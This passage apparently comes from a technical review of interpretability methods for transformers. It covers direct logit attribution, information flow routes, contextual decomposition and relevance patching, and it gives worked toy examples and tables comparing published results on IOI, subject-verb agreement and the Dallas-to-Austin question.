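In a toy model with a two-dimensional stream and three components, A, B and C, normalisation only divides the stream by its length. The outputs in the table below add up to $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The unembedding vectors are $(3, 1)$ for "Mary" and $(-2, 1)$ for "John", so their difference is $(5, 0)$ and the logit difference is $5 \cdot 3 / 5 = 3$.

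| Component | Output | Direct logit attribution | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4 | 4.58 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | −1.47 |
| C | (−2, 0) | −2 | −0.90 |

The attributions add up to the logit difference of 3. The last column shows how far the logit difference falls after subtracting the component's output and normalising again. Without B the stream is $(2, 1)$, the model divides by 2.24 instead of 5, and the logit difference rises from 3 to 4.47. B therefore lowers the logit difference, although its attribution is positive. Most of B's output doesn't distinguish the two names but does lengthen the stream, which shrinks A's contribution.

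Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared the attribution with the true direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. They then removed normalisation from the model by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement. The gap in the resulting model was zero. Prediction loss rose only slightly, but a researcher who analyses this model is explaining a fine-tuned model whose internals are similar but not identical to the original's. Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching noticeably more accurate, so most of the error in that method must have other causes.

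An error of this size does not necessarily change which components look important. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared projections onto the unembedding, computed without normalisation, with direct effects measured by path patching. For the strongest neurons of one MLP layer, the two differed only in magnitude. This check covered a few strong neurons in one task, whereas Baroni and colleagues averaged over all heads on ordinary text.

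Contributions to logits also don't translate into fixed contributions to probability. If only two names are possible, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 takes the probability of "Mary" from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only about three percentage points. *IG-Lens* (2026) tries to remove this limit by applying integrated gradients from layer to layer.

More importantly, direct logit attribution leaves out indirect effects. Suppose C reads the first coordinate of A's output and writes half of it back with the opposite sign. Removing A then also removes C's output and leaves only $(1, 3)$, with a logit difference of 1.58. The total effect of A is therefore 1.42, about a third of its attribution. A component can also be essential even if its output does not directly raise the answer's logit. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit act mainly by changing what the Name Movers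 attend to, and direct logit attribution does not measure this effect.

### Information flow routes

To reach earlier components, one can repeat the split at every layer. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, do this with a graph whose nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token position, one after each attention layer and one after each MLP. The edges are the operations that carry information between them. Their algorithm builds the circuit for a single prediction from the top down:

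1. Start at the final state of the stream at the last token.
2. List the vectors that add up to this state. After an MLP there are two, the MLP's output and the state before it. After an attention layer there is one vector for each head and each position the head can attend to, plus the state before it.
3. Score each vector by its importance to the sum, and keep the edges whose score is above a threshold $\tau$.
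4. Repeat from the nodes at the lower end of those edges, until the search reaches the embeddings.

The score of a part $z_j$ depends on how close it lies to the whole, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$:

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)},$$

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the example with three components, $y = (3, 4)$ and $\|y\|_1 = 7$. The distance from A to $y$ is $1 + 3 = 4$, so A's proximity is 3. The distance from B is 3, so B's proximity is 4. The distance from C is 9, which is greater than $\|y\|_1$, so C's proximity is 0. The importances of A, B and C are 0.43, 0.57 and 0.

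These numbers rank the components differently from direct logit attribution. B ranks first because it makes up most of the vector, although most of what it writes doesn't affect the choice between the names. C lowers the logit difference by 2 but scores zero, because the score measures each component's share of the whole vector and a component that points away from that vector gets no share.

Ferrando and Voita write a head's output as a sum over positions by treating the scale of each layer normalisation and the attention pattern as constants. With the attention weights $A_{ij}$ fixed at their values for this prompt, the head sends $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ from position $j$ to position $i$, where $x_j$ is the normalised state at $j$. They score each of these vectors separately, then add up the scores of all heads that connect the same two positions. MLPs tend to get higher scores than heads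 because the method doesn't split MLPs any further.

Each score is relative to the node directly above, so two successive edges with an importance of 0.05 both pass a threshold of 0.04, although together they account for only about 0.25% of the final state. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a tool for visualising transformers, also works backwards from the top, but it divides the flow that reaches a node among the components below, so the shares shrink on the way down.

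On IOI in GPT-2 Small, with $\tau = 0.03$, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included several heads outside the patched circuit that were active on nearly every prompt. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita traced routes for sentences with three different names and took the difference between the two sets. Previous Token Heads mattered for both kinds of sentence, so they are not specific to IOI. A single prompt is therefore enough to find the components that contribute to a prediction, but separating out the task-specific ones still requires a comparison with other prompts, which don't have to match the original token for token.

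The Greater-Than task shows how much such a comparison depends on the prompts. Earlier work used sentences with a start year ending in "01" as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the original sentences were just as important for these, which makes sense because a number after "01" still has to be greater than 1. When the start year ended in "00" instead, the heads that do the comparing became less important. Ferrando and Voita present this as evidence that patching is fragile, but the choice of contrast prompts also affects their own method when they use it to compare two sets of prompts.

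The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass and arithmetic on the stored activations. Ferrando and Voita report 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC on one GPU, which is about 100 times faster. They took the 8-minute figure from the ACDC study instead of timing both methods on the same machine.

This speed let them study ordinary text, for which nobody had designed prompt pairs. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from each of several sources, including web text, code, four languages, and addition and subtraction problems. Some heads were important almost everywhere, including heads that carry information from the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a word the tokeniser has split. Others were specialised. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for web text, and code, addition and languages other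 than English each had different specialised heads. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, though a few were active for only one. They found no heads specific to a single language.

They also found that the first full stop in a text often passes through most of the model nearly unchanged, with almost no contribution from the attention heads and MLPs in the middle layers. Later tokens then attend to it much as they attend to the marker at the start of the text. This happened even when the full stop was part of an abbreviation such as "St."

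Ferrando and Voita decomposed the specialised heads' value and output matrices and projected the main directions onto the vocabulary to check what the heads write. Code heads promoted tokens such as "return", "filename" and "iOS", which supports the idea that these heads deal with code. Ferrando and Voita did not ablate the heads, so they did not measure how much worse the model would do at code or addition without them.

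*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models process different languages, used the routes together with path patching. According to the paper, the routes method has the advantage of not needing matched prompts, but the disadvantage of finding more generic components and larger circuits.

### Contextual decomposition

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split each activation into only two parts in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. Their method, contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), estimates how much of a later activation comes from a particular head. It adapts an earlier technique that traces the output of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, back to words in the input.

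For a source head $s$ with activation $a(s)$ on the prompt and mean activation $\mu(s)$ over a reference set, the relevant part is $\beta = a(s) - \mu(s)$ and the irrelevant part is $\gamma = \mu(s)$. CD-T carries both parts forward through the model, and they add up to the true activation at every point.

A linear map with weights $W$ and bias $b$ acts on each part separately and divides the bias in proportion to their sizes:

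$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b .$$

This rule splits the queries, keys and values of an attention head. The relevant part of an attention score is then the product of the relevant query and the relevant key, and everything else is irrelevant. If the query is 3, the key is 2, and 1 of each is relevant, the score is 6, with a relevant part of 1 and an irrelevant part of 5. The attention weights $A$ and the weighted values $z$ follow the same pattern:

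$$\beta_A = \text{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}), \qquad \gamma_A = A - \beta_A,$$

$$\beta_z = \beta_A\,\beta_v, \qquad \gamma_z = A v - \beta_z .$$

CD-T therefore doesn't hold the attention pattern fixed, but it only partly accounts for changes in it. Since $\beta_z$ contains $\beta_v$ as a factor, a source that changes a head's queries without changing any value the head reads gets a relevant output of zero. If a source changes only the values, its relevant scores are all zero, and the softmax of those scores spreads attention evenly. With ten positions, the rule then passes on a tenth of the relevant value at each one, even if the head actually puts 90% of its attention on one of them.

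For the remaining operations, Hsu and colleagues refer to earlier versions of the technique and state the general principle that terms depending only on $\beta$ are relevant and the rest are irrelevant. For the nonlinear function $g$ in an MLP, the relevant part is $g(\beta)$ and the irrelevant part is $g(\beta + \gamma) - g(\beta)$. Suppose $g$ sets negative numbers to zero, $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is −3. The neuron's real output is 0, but the method splits it into a relevant 2 and an irrelevant −2. The paper gives no separate equation for layer normalisation. Holding its scale constant, as Ferrando and Voita do, makes it a linear map, so the rule for linear maps applies.

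Hsu and colleagues describe the equations as free of approximation, and the two parts always add up exactly. But assigning the mixed terms to the irrelevant part is a convention, and a different convention would give different scores.

The search for a circuit starts with the model's output as the target. CD-T computes the relevance of every earlier head $s$ to the current targets $T$ as

$$R(s, T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\|\beta_t\|_1}{\|\gamma_t\|_1},$$

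except that for the output itself it usually applies the task's metric to $\beta$. The heads with the highest scores join the circuit and become the next targets. A pruning step then removes heads one at a time wherever the circuit does better without them, and the search ends when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

Neither step can be done in a single forward pass. Each decomposition takes about as much compute as one pass, and the search has to cover all the candidate heads. Pruning also runs the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, so although CD-T computes its scores without patching, the full procedure still relies on it.

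It still needs reference data as well. Hsu and colleagues write that it requires no manually crafted examples, but in their experiments the mean $\mu$ came from the corrupted prompts that earlier studies had designed for each task:

| Task | Model | Prompts behind the mean | Share of nodes in the best circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | Sentences with three random names | 0.4% |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | 100 sentences with an impossible end year | 5.5% |
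| Docstring | Four-layer model without MLPs | Functions with random variable names | 31.3% |

In the docstring task, the model has to continue a Python function's documentation with the name of the next variable. The IOI circuit is so small partly because it consists of heads at particular token positions, while the other two consist of whole heads. All three leave the MLPs untouched.

Hsu and colleagues compared the heads with circuits found by hand. Averaged over the tasks, CD-T reached an area under the ROC curve of 97%, meaning a randomly chosen head from the manual circuit outranked a randomly chosen head outside it 97% of the time. It was particularly good at finding Negative Name Movers and Backup Name Movers, which other methods often miss. Hsu and colleagues also followed the steps of the original IOI analysis and found three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. When heads were added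 in order of importance, CD-T's circuits needed fewer heads than EAP's to match the full model's score, but manual circuits of the same size outperformed both.

A circuit can score close to the full model on a task's metric and still get many answers wrong. On docstrings, the final CD-T circuit scored 3.24, compared with 3.66 for the full model. The full model had answered all of the prompts correctly, but the circuit gave the right variable name on only 57% of them.

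On an A100 GPU, CD-T took seconds, about as long as EAP, while ACDC often took hours. Ferrando and Voita cite only 8 minutes for ACDC, so the speed gains over ACDC for their method and for CD-T aren't comparable.

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, adapted CD-T to natural text, where no corrupted version of a sentence suggests itself. They classified the sentiment of Indonesian texts with Llama 3.2 and computed $\mu$ from ordinary examples, with the same number from each class so that the mean would not lean towards one label. This removes the counterfactual prompts but still takes a labelled set of texts. They also replaced the unsigned score, which can select heads that push towards the wrong label, with a signed one:

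$$R(s, t) = \beta_{s \to t}(y_c) - \frac{1}{|Y'|}\sum_{y \in Y'} \beta_{s \to t}(y).$$

Here $\beta_{s \to t}(y)$ is the relevant part of the logit for label $y$, $y_c$ is the correct label, and $Y'$ is the set of other labels. For targets inside the model, the method projects the relevant part onto the corresponding unembedding direction, as in direct logit attribution.

In the model with one billion parameters, the circuit contained an average of 63 of the 512 heads. Keeping only these heads retained 81% of the model's accuracy on Indonesian, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 53%. Keeping only the same number of random heads from outside the circuit retained 43%, and ablating those lowered accuracy by 14%.

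### Whether a large contribution is a causal one

Ferrando and Voita see avoiding interventions as an advantage, because backup components then can't compensate and mask an effect. That is true, but without an intervention, we can't tell whether changing a component would have changed the answer. Several studies have directly compared methods with and without interventions.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how DeepMind's large language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It ranked components by their direct effect on the correct answer's logit, then patched each of the top 45 to measure its total effect. The two measures can disagree because a component's indirect effects can cancel or reverse its direct effect. The study suggests that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong. It also says the measurements may be faulty, because patching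 mixes activations from different prompts and the direct-effect calculation holds the normalisation scale fixed.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a small model that predicts the next vector in a numerical sequence and seems to rely on cancellation. Heads in its first layer write in the direction of the right answer, and heads in its third layer write in the opposite direction. The paper proposes that the early heads overshoot and the later ones correct them. If so, both groups are necessary for an accurate answer, but a method that keeps only contributions toward the right answer would drop the correction.

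The sign of a head's contribution can be misleading. Nur'aini and colleagues ablated heads with negative scores, which should work against the correct label. In the model with three billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on Indonesian by 31%, while ablating the same number of random heads from outside the circuit reduced it by only 4%. The model evidently relied on some of the negative heads. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 4% when the negative heads were ablated and by 14% when random ones were, so the result doesn't hold across sizes.

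Suppressive heads are a problem for related methods too. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) passes a logit's value back through the layers, much like relevance propagation, which follows gradients under modified rules. The paper reports that its method misses the Negative Name Movers and attributes this to stopping at the logits instead of continuing to the probabilities.

A separate problem is that information flow routes treat attention patterns as fixed. They contain an edge for the name that a Name Mover copies, but none for whatever made the head attend to that name. If an S-Inhibition Head appears in the routes, it is because the head wrote a large vector into the last token's stream, not because the method traced its influence on the Name Movers' queries. ACC++, the method of Franco and colleagues, also uses one forward pass, but Makou and colleagues describe it as working from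 the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends.

The broadest causal test of information flow routes comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They built circuits of ten sizes from each method's scores, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from counterfactual prompts, and measured faithfulness. Their distance score is the area between the faithfulness curve and a constant value of 1, so lower is better. The routes usually beat randomly chosen edges, but not always:

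| Task and model | Information flow routes | Random edges |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.75 |

On GPT-2 Small, gradient methods such as EAP scored about 0.03. Arora and colleagues later compared relevance propagation with the Llama figures. The test puts the routes at a disadvantage because a generic component has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so including it uses up edges without making the circuit more faithful. That could explain a mediocre score, but it less easily explains why the routes did worse than chance on the two larger models.

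Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit, so they could check the edges against that circuit instead of relying on ablation. On this model, the routes and EAP-IG both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.71, compared with 0.44 for random scores.

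## Gradient attribution to neurons without a counterfactual prompt

Information flow routes score a component by its share of the vector it writes into, whether or not that share favours the answer. A gradient is computed from a chosen logit, so it can score a component by how much the component affects that logit, directly or through later layers. Ordinary gradients become unreliable in deep networks, so relevance patching (RelP) replaces them with coefficients from a modified backward pass. The paper *RelP* tested this on pairs of prompts and left behaviours without a known counterfactual to future work. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time, applied it to single MLP neurons, and also tried it without the second prompt.

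### Fixing the nonlinear steps

RelP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output score backwards and divides it among the components below, keeping the total the same from layer to layer. The model runs forwards as usual, but during the backward pass the software treats certain numbers as constants, fixed at their values on that input. This gives a replacement model that needs no training and has exactly the same output as the original on that input.

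The version for Llama 3.1 uses four rules. In these rules, $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which acts as a gate inside Llama's activation function, SiLU.

| Operation | Formula | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x / \sigma$ | Hold the scale $\sigma$ constant |
| Activation function | $x \cdot s(x)$ | Hold the gate $s(x)$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ | Hold the attention weights $A_{ij}$ constant |
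| Product of two inputs | $g \cdot u$ | Halve the gradient |

Normalisation shows why the ordinary gradient needs changing. Doubling the residual stream also doubles its scale, so the normalised vector stays the same. The gradient along the stream's own direction is therefore zero, and activation times gradient, summed over everything in the stream, comes to zero as well. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, where the logit difference was 3, the scores are:

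| Component | Ordinary gradient | Scale held constant | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.08 | 4 | 4.58 |
| B | −0.80 | 1 | −1.47 |
| C | −1.28 | −2 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0 | 3 | |

With the scale held constant, the scores equal those of direct logit attribution, including its error on B. They still add up to the logit difference, so a correct total does not guarantee that each component's score is correct. The ordinary gradient gives B the right sign.

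The rule for the activation function corrects a similar problem. At an input of −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28, but its slope there is almost zero, so the ordinary gradient attributes almost none of the output to the input. Holding the gate constant at 0.22 attributes the whole output to the input, because $-1.28 \times 0.22 = -0.28$. The attention rule is the same simplification that Ferrando and Voita make.

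The half rule applies to gated MLPs, which most modern language models use. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. If they are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. The gradient with respect to the first is 3, so its score is $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the second also scores 6. The total of 12 is twice the activation, so without a correction, attribution would double every time a path went through a gated MLP. Halving the gradient gives each factor a score of 3. GPT-2 and Pythia don't have gated MLPs, so they don't need this rule.

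After these changes, each operation satisfies $f(a) = J a$, where $a$ is its input and $J$ is its modified gradient. For a metric $m$,

$$\nabla_f m \cdot f(a) = \nabla_f m \cdot J a = \nabla_a m \cdot a .$$

The left side is the total attribution to the operation's output, and the right side is the total attribution to its input. These are equal, so attribution is conserved from the logits down to the embeddings. (A bias term, which Llama's layers don't have, would receive some of the attribution.) Integrated gradients has the same property but needs several backward passes to approximate it. Conservation applies to the total attribution at a given depth, including attribution to what bypasses the MLP in the residual stream. Neurons in different layers can have overlapping scores because the same contribution may pass through several of them.

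*RelP* checked the scores against activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names had swapped roles. The table gives the correlation with the patching results, first for attribution patching and then for RelP, in four of the eight models:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
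| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was more accurate in almost every case, and far more accurate for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. In Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models, its results still agreed only moderately with patching.

### Scores with and without the second prompt

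Let $v(x)$ be a neuron's activation on the original prompt $x$, and $v(x')$ its activation on the counterfactual prompt $x'$. With $m_{\text{repl}}$ as the metric computed on the replacement model, the two versions of the score are

$$\text{paired: } \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{repl}}(x)}{\partial v}, \qquad \text{unpaired: } v(x)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{repl}}(x)}{\partial v}.$$

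(*RelP* subtracts in the opposite order because it estimates the effect of patching in the counterfactual value.) The unpaired version uses zero as the baseline instead of the counterfactual activation. It takes one forward and one backward pass, while the paired version takes one more forward pass for the second prompt.

Take two neurons and suppose that all gradients are 1:

| Neuron | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Paired score | Unpaired score |
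|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Neuron A has the same activation on both prompts, so it can't explain why the answer changes between them. But it does push towards the answer on the original prompt, which makes it part of how the model produces that answer, and the unpaired score counts this contribution. Dropping the counterfactual prompt therefore keeps mechanisms that both prompts share. If A's activation were 4 on both prompts, it would even rank above B.

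A well-chosen metric can provide some of the contrast that a counterfactual prompt would. If $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", a neuron that raises all verb logits equally has a gradient of about zero, so it is left out of the circuit. A neuron that favours "are" regardless of the subject is still included. If $m$ is the sum of the highest logits, both neurons are included.

Arora and colleagues ran into this problem when they traced ordinary questions with that second kind of metric. The same 12 neurons appeared in the circuits of every dataset, at many token positions. The researchers removed these neurons by hand because they are always active and seemed to contribute nothing specific to a task. In an experiment where the model had to infer a user's gender, seven of the 12 had average scores of roughly 3% to 13.5%, while a neuron needed only 0.5% of the total to enter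 a circuit.

Removing these neurons may also discard some information. Several of them nearly always had lower scores when the user was non-binary than when the user was male or female, so a neuron can be active on every prompt and still contribute different amounts to different answers. This doesn't prove that the neurons represent gender, because a score also depends on the gradient, and therefore on what later layers do with the neuron's output.

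### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues measured how small a neuron circuit can be on four kinds of subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest kind uses prompts such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are". The others put the verb inside a relative clause, after a relative clause or after a phrase such as "near the cars". For each kind, they scored the nodes on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts and averaged the scores. They kept the highest-scoring nodes as the task circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs, mean-ablating the nodes outside it. The metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms.

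The nodes could be an MLP layer's activations, with one number per neuron, or its outputs, which mix the neurons together. When nodes were scored with integrated gradients, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs. This is probably because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors representing meaningful quantities in single neurons rather than in single coordinates of the output.

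The distribution of scores fits this explanation. Scores varied more across activations than across outputs, so it took fewer activations to reach the same total. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread over much of the model's depth, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were heavily concentrated in the last two layers.

RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every comparison, although it took one backward pass and integrated gradients took 10. A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, was nearly perfectly faithful and complete. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each position. These circuits contain only neurons, and the ablation leaves the attention heads running. The 200 neurons therefore account for the part of the behaviour that depends on the MLP layers, but they don't explain how attention carries information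 from the subject to the verb.

The SAEs in the comparison had eight times as many features as there were dimensions in the activations they reconstructed, and their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a node. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but RelP closed this gap. RelP also slightly improved the circuits from those SAEs, but not the circuits from SAEs trained on the residual stream.

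*RelP* reports a different result for Pythia-70M. Using the same SAEs as Marks and colleagues, it found the same large gap between features and neurons, so better scoring alone was evidently not enough to make neuron circuits small in this model. This fits the explanation that earlier comparisons measured MLP outputs, though Pythia-70M is also much smaller and has a different kind of MLP. Removing the SAE error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged Pythia's performance, which shows how much SAE circuits can depend on these nodes.

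#### Without the counterfactual prompts

Arora and colleagues repeated the search with only the original prompt from each training pair, using zero as the baseline for both integrated gradients and RelP. With integrated gradients, MLP activations again gave considerably smaller circuits of the same quality than the alternatives. RelP improved both faithfulness and completeness over integrated gradients and needed fewer neurons for a good score. When Arora and colleagues replaced mean ablation with zero ablation in the test, activations were still the best choice and RelP still beat integrated gradients.

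These results show that the search can find a good circuit without running a second prompt. But the experiment still relied on two features of paired prompts that much open-ended text lacks. The metric in both the search and the test was the difference between the right verb and the wrong one, so someone had to name the wrong answer. The prompts also came from templates in which each position always has the same grammatical role, which allowed scores to be averaged by position.

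Testing with mean ablation also puts the unpaired search at a disadvantage, much as the benchmark disadvantaged information flow routes. A neuron with the same activation on every prompt can get a high unpaired score, but replacing its activation with the mean changes nothing. Zero ablation does measure that neuron's effect. RelP came out ahead with both kinds of ablation, so its advantage is less likely to depend on how the test treats such neurons.

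#### Connections between neurons

A circuit also needs edges. To score the edge from a source neuron $v_s$ to a target neuron $v_t$, the method works out how much of the target's activation comes from the source and multiplies that fraction by the target's own score:

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{1}{v_t}\left(v_s \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}\right)\text{RelP}(v_t).$$

This also uses the modified gradient. If the source contributes 2 of the target's activation of 4, and the target's score is 3, the flow along the edge is 3 × 2/4 = 1.5.

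The gradient can also include paths through other neurons between the two. Blocking it at the intermediate MLP layers leaves only the direct effect of one neuron on the other. Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients to compare both versions on the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them. Direct effects gave the best circuits, which reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. The ranking of connections is useful, but that is still far too many edges for anyone to read.

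### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced questions that have no counterfactual prompt at all. "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They wrote 50 questions of this type for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and traced a separate circuit for each one:

1. Give the model the question, with "Answer:" already written at the start of its reply, and use the sum of its five highest next-token logits as the metric.
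2. Compute the unpaired score of every neuron.
3. Keep the neurons whose score is at least 0.5% of that sum, apart from the 12 that are always active.
4. Use direct effects to score the edges between them.

For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues read automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to and picked 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same groups in a different model. The agreement is striking, but Arora and colleagues knew about the earlier findings when they chose the 23 neurons. Their explanation also leaves out the other 234 neurons.

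They tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying the activations of all neurons in a group by a constant $\alpha$ between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer, possibly because the word "state" affects the answer partly by changing where attention heads attend, which this method doesn't trace.

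A single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect by itself. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice the normal value on all 50 questions. On most of them, this was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A neuron found without a counterfactual prompt can therefore be causally important.

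Steering at −4 or 4 times the normal activation is a weaker kind of evidence, because extreme values may produce effects that the neurons don't have in normal operation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, used the milder test of setting each group to zero. They also automated the grouping. For each neuron, their system calculates how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each of the top logits. It then puts neurons with similar profiles in the same cluster, and a language model writes a description of the cluster. With 64 clusters, the Dallas question gave these results:

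| Cluster set to zero | Probability of the answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

The second row fits the two-step explanation well. Without the neurons that push the model towards naming a capital, it outputs the state it has already computed. Setting most of the other clusters to zero had little effect. Some of these clusters may be redundant with one another, and others may contribute a lot to the logits without changing which answer has the highest logit, as neuron A does in the paired example.

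The same study applied *ADAG* to a prompt on which Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. The user complains of "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in a hurry. *ADAG* traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. Without steering, 28% of the model's replies were harmful. Setting a cluster that responds to the word "pills" to zero raised this to 88%, and doubling a cluster that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Steering also increased the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21% in the first case and 13% in the second. Across the variants, the rate of harmful replies had a correlation of −0.70 with attribution to the "pills" cluster and 0.71 with attribution to the "ridiculous" cluster, consistent in direction with the steering results.

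This example goes further than a one-word factual answer because the behaviour is a whole reply and the researchers traced only the point just before the reply began. They still relied on many related prompts to form the clusters.

### Influence through attention

Like information flow routes, RelP with fixed attention weights leaves out a neuron's effect on where heads attend. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues say they haven't yet studied attribution through queries and keys for MLP neurons.

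The strong IOI correlations in *RelP* don't show how much this matters, because none of those experiments used the attention rule, so the gradient could pass through the attention weights. The agreement experiments did use the rule and still found nearly complete circuits, but they may be an easy case. The singular and plural prompts have the same structure, so a head can attend to the subject in both and carry over a different value. In IOI, the position of the correct name changes between sentences, so the model's answer depends on where it attends.

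### What a neuron responds to

A neuron can matter for a task and still have no single meaning. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 has the highest score at the subject noun in one of the agreement circuits. Its activation is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Its automatic descriptions mention the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts", neither of which suggests a neuron for English plurals.

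Addition problems have the same difficulty. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each final digit, they found at least one neuron whose score separated sums ending in that digit from the others with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 for neurons that count against the digit. As a check, they also looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which should have no special role in decimal addition, the AUC stayed close to chance, so the final-digit result is unlikely to come from searching through many neurons. But the description of the neuron for sums ending in 7 refers to years and US presidents, so a researcher who chose neurons by their descriptions, as in the Dallas example, would probably have left it out.

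*ADAG* avoids some of this by describing a cluster by its role in the task instead of by the text that activates its neurons most. On the Dallas circuit, another model predicted the clusters' effects on the logits better from the automatic descriptions (average correlation 0.81) than from a human expert's (0.65). Labels can still mislead. In the medical example, setting a cluster called "urgent medication reminders" to zero stopped all harmful replies, but *ADAG* concludes that the cluster seems to handle instruction following in general.

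Some concepts also had no dedicated neuron. When Llama had to give the opposite of a word in nine languages, Arora and colleagues found hundreds of neurons specific to a language and dozens specific to a word or a property such as temperature. They found none that represented "opposite" across all the prompts, and no single neuron that controlled the language of the answer. The model may spread such information over many neurons, or the attention heads may carry it, in which case a circuit of neurons would not include it.

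### Other models

Activations also gave much smaller circuits than outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, again by a factor of about 100 in the 2B model. Neuron circuits in these models came close to those made from SAE features, and using SAEs with more features did not change the result much. These tests used paired prompts, so the unpaired agreement results come from Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* extends its analyses to Qwen3 32B.

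Applying the method to a new architecture also requires a suitable rule for each kind of nonlinear operation. *RelP* lists this as a disadvantage compared with ordinary gradients, which work on any model. Its moderate correlations on Qwen2 7B are a reason to check the scores against real interventions on each new model.

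## Finding the signals that make an attention head attend

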